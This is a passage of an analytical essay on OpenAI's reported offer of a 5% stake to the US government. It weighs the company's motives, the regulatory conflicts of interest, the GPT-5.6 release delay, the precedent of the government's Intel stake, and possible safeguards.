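In the quoted remarks, Musk doesn't say how high the income would be or who would pay for it. Paying everyone in the United States $60,000 a year would cost about $20 trillion, more than 60% of the country's current output. If output grew tenfold, as Musk's predictions seem to require, the same payment would take about 6%. That would be affordable, but people who lost their jobs before then would need help much earlier. And as Altman would point out, $60,000 might no longer count as a high income in an economy ten times larger.

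In its response, the Basic Income Earth Network treated Altman as a possible ally. Knight lists his call for public ownership alongside Amodei's and Musk's proposals, under a headline about several AI leaders proposing a basic income. Calling Altman's proposal a basic income stretches the term, since a public fund needn't pay out any cash.

Knight argues that AI companies will themselves need people to have a basic income, to sustain demand for their products and keep politics stable. Robert Reich, whom he quotes, similarly hopes that AI's leaders will realise how much they depend on "a consuming public with enough income and wealth". This dependence would give any one company only a weak incentive to pay for a basic income. If OpenAI gave away $1 billion, people would spend most of it on rent and groceries, and very little would come back to OpenAI. The companies might all benefit if each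 had to contribute, but that would take a law, and Reich thinks the hard part is finding the political will to pass one.

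## What would OpenAI gain, and could its part-owner still regulate it?

Giving shares to the government could help OpenAI in ways that paying for a basic income wouldn't. Federal officials buy AI, enforce competition law and write safety rules, and in the summer of 2026 they got OpenAI to delay its most powerful model. If the government owned part of the company, it would share the loss whenever such a decision lowered OpenAI's value.

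### Why OpenAI might want a public stake

Altman may simply be worried about concentrated wealth. He was promoting shared ownership in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, and his 2021 plan would have taken shares from every large company. The richest 1% of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own about 2.5%, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode.

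But Altman's proposals have become much smaller. The 2021 plan would have given the public about 5% of each large company within two years and more after that, whereas the talks reported in 2026 were about 5% in total. A 5% stake would do very little to prevent a handful of companies or people from controlling AI, which Altman fears will happen (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

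AI's unpopularity suggests a more self-interested motive. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Polls in 2026 showed that most Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and voters in both parties were angry about data centres, according to Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*. Investors told Axios in July that the 5% idea looked like a PR stunt.

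If so, OpenAI went about it strangely, because it discussed the stake in private and declined to comment when the Financial Times found out. Altman then complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The accusation better fits the public wealth fund in OpenAI's April paper, because the company published that itself.

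Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, thinks Altman wants investors to see that the government is on OpenAI's side. If they expect officials to help it win contracts, they will be keener to buy its shares when it lists on the stock market. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing by early July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Mallaby believes the company needs the help because it is losing money and, by his analysis, raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in March.

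If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, existing shareholders would own 95% of the company. They would still gain financially if the government's backing raised OpenAI's value by more than about 5.3%.

Mallaby's co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. But OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target by December, which fits Mallaby's view better. Anthropic, however, listed in November at well over $1 trillion without any known government stake, five months after the Commerce Department had forced its best models offline. So a leading AI company can attract investors without having the government as a shareholder.

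Others suspect that OpenAI wants protection in case things go wrong. Zuckerman argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund could shield AI companies from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could backstop the company's borrowing for chips, but quickly withdrew the remark. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

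A 5% stake wouldn't oblige a government to rescue OpenAI. It would also be a weak financial reason for a rescue, since spending $100 billion to protect a holding worth $62.5 billion would make no sense. A government that did save the company would probably be worried about jobs, the stock market or national security, and it would have those worries even if it owned no shares.

OpenAI may also hope that giving away a small stake will prevent the government from taking more. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* accuses Altman of using Sanders's language about sharing wealth to make a much smaller stake look good. At OpenAI's March valuation, the gap between 5% and the 50% that Sanders wants was $383 billion. But Altman reportedly suggested a stake in early 2025, long before Sanders wrote his bill, and OpenAI's April paper proposed higher taxes on corporate income and capital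 gains. Congress could also raise the company's taxes after accepting its shares.

OpenAI could have several of these motives at once, and none of them would make the stake a bad deal for the public. If OpenAI donates $42.6 billion in shares to win political support in Washington, the public still gets the shares. The motives are more useful for judging what OpenAI might expect in return.

### How owning shares could affect decisions

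Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI when the company is worth $1.25 trillion. A safety rule that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the public $6.25 billion. The rule's benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks, would be spread across the country and wouldn't appear in the fund's accounts. An official who wanted the fund to do well would therefore have a reason to weaken the rule or delay it.

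The same temptation would arise in competition cases. If regulators let OpenAI buy a rival, the government would share in the higher profits, while customers paid the higher prices. The temptation would also arise when OpenAI bid against Google for a federal contract, because choosing OpenAI would make the government's shares more valuable. An official who wanted to boast about a 5% stake might even overpay OpenAI, although each extra dollar would add only about five cents to the stake's value, because the official wouldn't personally bear the loss.

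The $6.25 billion is less than 0.1% of what the whole government spends in a year, so the temptation from a 5% stake would be more political than financial. A 50% stake in the whole industry would create a greater financial temptation. If Sanders's fund were worth $7 trillion, as his office estimates, a rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% would cost it $700 billion. His bill directs the fund's managers to promote public safety, but Congress would still have less money to pay out.

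### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing powerful AI models before release. The system didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration had asked the company to limit the launch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval, according to unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

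The next day, OpenAI gave about 20 partners access, a number The Stack attributes to Bloomberg. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. It called the delay voluntary but said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

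The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested GPT-5.6. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). That day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

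Altman had reportedly raised the 5% stake with Lutnick and Bessent too. The Financial Times published its story about the stake on 2 July, in the middle of the delay. So OpenAI seems to have been discussing a gift of shares with the officials who were influencing when it could sell its best product.

No evidence has emerged that the talks, which had started more than a year earlier, got GPT-5.6 released sooner. Anthropic, which isn't known to have offered any shares, regained the use of its models about a week before GPT-5.6 came out. However, the government had treated Anthropic more harshly. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic kept them offline worldwide for most of June. OpenAI, by comparison, received a request and was delayed by two weeks. Officials might have favoured OpenAI, judged Anthropic's models more dangerous,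 or learned from the first case.

Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the government hadn't published any criteria for these decisions or a way to appeal them. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". If the government owned part of OpenAI under such a system and approved its model before a rival's, neither company could prove whether the shares had made a difference.

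The episode does show that officials were willing to hold up OpenAI while discussing a stake in it. But they didn't own any shares, and a short delay would have cost a shareholder very little. Even if it had knocked 1% off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% owner would have lost $426 million, roughly what the federal government spends in half an hour. Deciding whether to ban a model that investors were counting on would be a much harder test.

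### What the government did at Intel

The government's 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel is better evidence of how it behaves as a shareholder. That August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and then met him at the White House. A Commerce Department lawyer later warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer said the board could refuse to hand over shares, but that "rejection will have consequences".

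According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), these remarks come from Intel's notes, which became public through a lawsuit. The directors didn't find the proposed terms attractive but approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms.

The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. This included $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme (The D&O Diary, 2026). In return, it got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company.

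Before the deal, Lutnick promised that the government wouldn't meddle in Intel's business and would hold non-voting shares, according to Fortune (2025). The government ended up with ordinary shares, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote as the directors wanted. These terms limit political interference, but they also help the directors keep their jobs if other shareholders turn against them.

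Officials promoted Intel anyway. Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times story that Mallaby describes. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple had agreed to buy Intel's chips, which lifted Intel's share price (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). Mallaby thinks Altman is hoping for this kind of help.

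Intel also consulted the government when it didn't have to. In August, Tan called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The government didn't buy any of the new shares, so owning part of a company hasn't always led it to invest more.

Trump boasted on 2 July that the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months" on Intel. The government's shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June but about $24 billion by 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). That was still a gain of about $15.5 billion, or $46 for each American. Nobody has received that money, though, because Intel suspended its dividend in 2024 and the government has kept its shares.

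It is hard to know how much of Intel's gain came from the government's help. Two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also hit record highs in June and then lost more than half their value. But Mallaby notes that by the summer Intel had risen far more than the main index of chip shares, which suggests that government backing accounted for some of the gain.

In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department. He argues that the CHIPS Act doesn't let the government demand shares in exchange for grants and that the board gave in to extortion. Lutnick says federal law authorised the deal. The case moved to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December.

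If Paisner wins, the government's other CHIPS Act investments, in companies such as IBM and GlobalFoundries, could also be in doubt (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*). A gift from OpenAI wouldn't depend on that law. But the Intel notes are a reason to be careful with the word "gift", since a company might offer shares because it fears what officials would otherwise do.

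### Thirty deals and no single owner

Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations has counted 30 announced deals since January 2025 in which the government has taken shares or rights to buy them. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than their combined announced value of $26.7 billion.

The Commerce Department made 17 of the deals and the Defense Department seven. Others came from the Energy Department and the government's International Development Finance Corporation. The companies include rare-earth miners, quantum computer builders and chipmakers. Patterson points out that no single law authorises these holdings as a portfolio, and no single agency is accountable for them. Hillman says officials put much more effort into choosing investments than into planning how to sell them.

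When the government took stakes in companies during earlier crises, it usually had a clearer purpose and a way to end its ownership. After 2008 it took about 60% of the carmaker General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, and it had sold both stakes by the end of 2013. It lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, but it had bought the shares to save the company, not to make a profit.

Hillman thinks a government should usually invest only when an industry is strategically important and private investors are unwilling to provide enough money. AI is strategically important, but OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars privately, so it seems to fail the second condition. A donated stake could still make sense as a way to share wealth, but that is a different justification from the one for investing in a rare-earth mine.

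### Taxes, tobacco and fuel

The best reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that governments already profit from companies they regulate. The blog post criticizing the 5% offer concedes this. Britain collects a lot of tax from fossil fuels but has still promoted electric cars, and governments tax cigarettes while restricting their sale. If OpenAI ever makes a profit, the US government will gain far more from corporate tax than from a 5% stake.

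This reply is a good answer to the claim that any financial interest makes regulation impossible, but it is weaker when the government owns a stake in one company. The government taxes the profits of OpenAI's rivals too, so it gains little by moving business from one company to another. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain from favouring OpenAI.

Tobacco companies owned partly or wholly by governments are a closer comparison, and governments' record of regulating them is mixed. Ownership can make regulation harder, but it doesn't always prevent it. Japan's government holds more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the country's indoor smoking ban exempts many small bars and restaurants. Thailand's government owns the country's main cigarette maker outright, yet in 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging.

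### Which safeguards would help?

Each safeguard deals with only part of the conflict.

| Safeguard | Objection it meets | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Politicians could run the company | Officials could still promote it |
| An independent fund | The same officials would regulate the company and manage its shares | The president could still want the fund to do well |
| Equal stakes in all large AI companies | The government would favour one company | It might favour the industry over the public |
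| Published release rules, with appeals | Officials could make deals in private | The rules themselves could be weak |
| Approval by Congress | The government lacks legal authority | Companies could lobby for better terms |
| A ban on rescues | Taxpayers could end up covering losses | A later Congress could repeal it |

Non-voting shares would do the least to resolve the government's conflict of interest as a regulator, because it would profit from its shares whether or not it could vote them. Officials could promote Intel and influence its plans without a board seat. Non-voting shares would also rule out the control Sanders wants.

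An independent fund would help more. If Lutnick's department tests AI models, someone outside the department should hold the shares and negotiate for them. Norway gives this job to managers at its central bank. Hillman would also like an American fund to have some protection from politics, but worries that this "may be too much to ask". The law could at least require the fund to sell shares gradually on a fixed schedule. Officials would then have fewer chances to time a sale for political reasons, and the public would eventually get some cash.

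Altman's reported plan for every leading AI company to give up 5% of its shares would mostly solve the problem of favouritism between them. But it would also give the government a reason to protect the whole industry from strict safety rules or from new competitors that hadn't donated shares. The government would have less reason to protect the industry if its fund owned a little of everything, including companies that AI might harm, but the public would then get a smaller share of any AI boom.

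Published rules for releasing models would be useful even if the government never owned a share. Altman told CNBC that he supports government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He has also proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI. Axios suggests this could let the government invest without regulating as heavily. If the forum published its standards, it would be easier to see when Washington treated one company more gently than another, but American officials would still decide how strictly to apply them.
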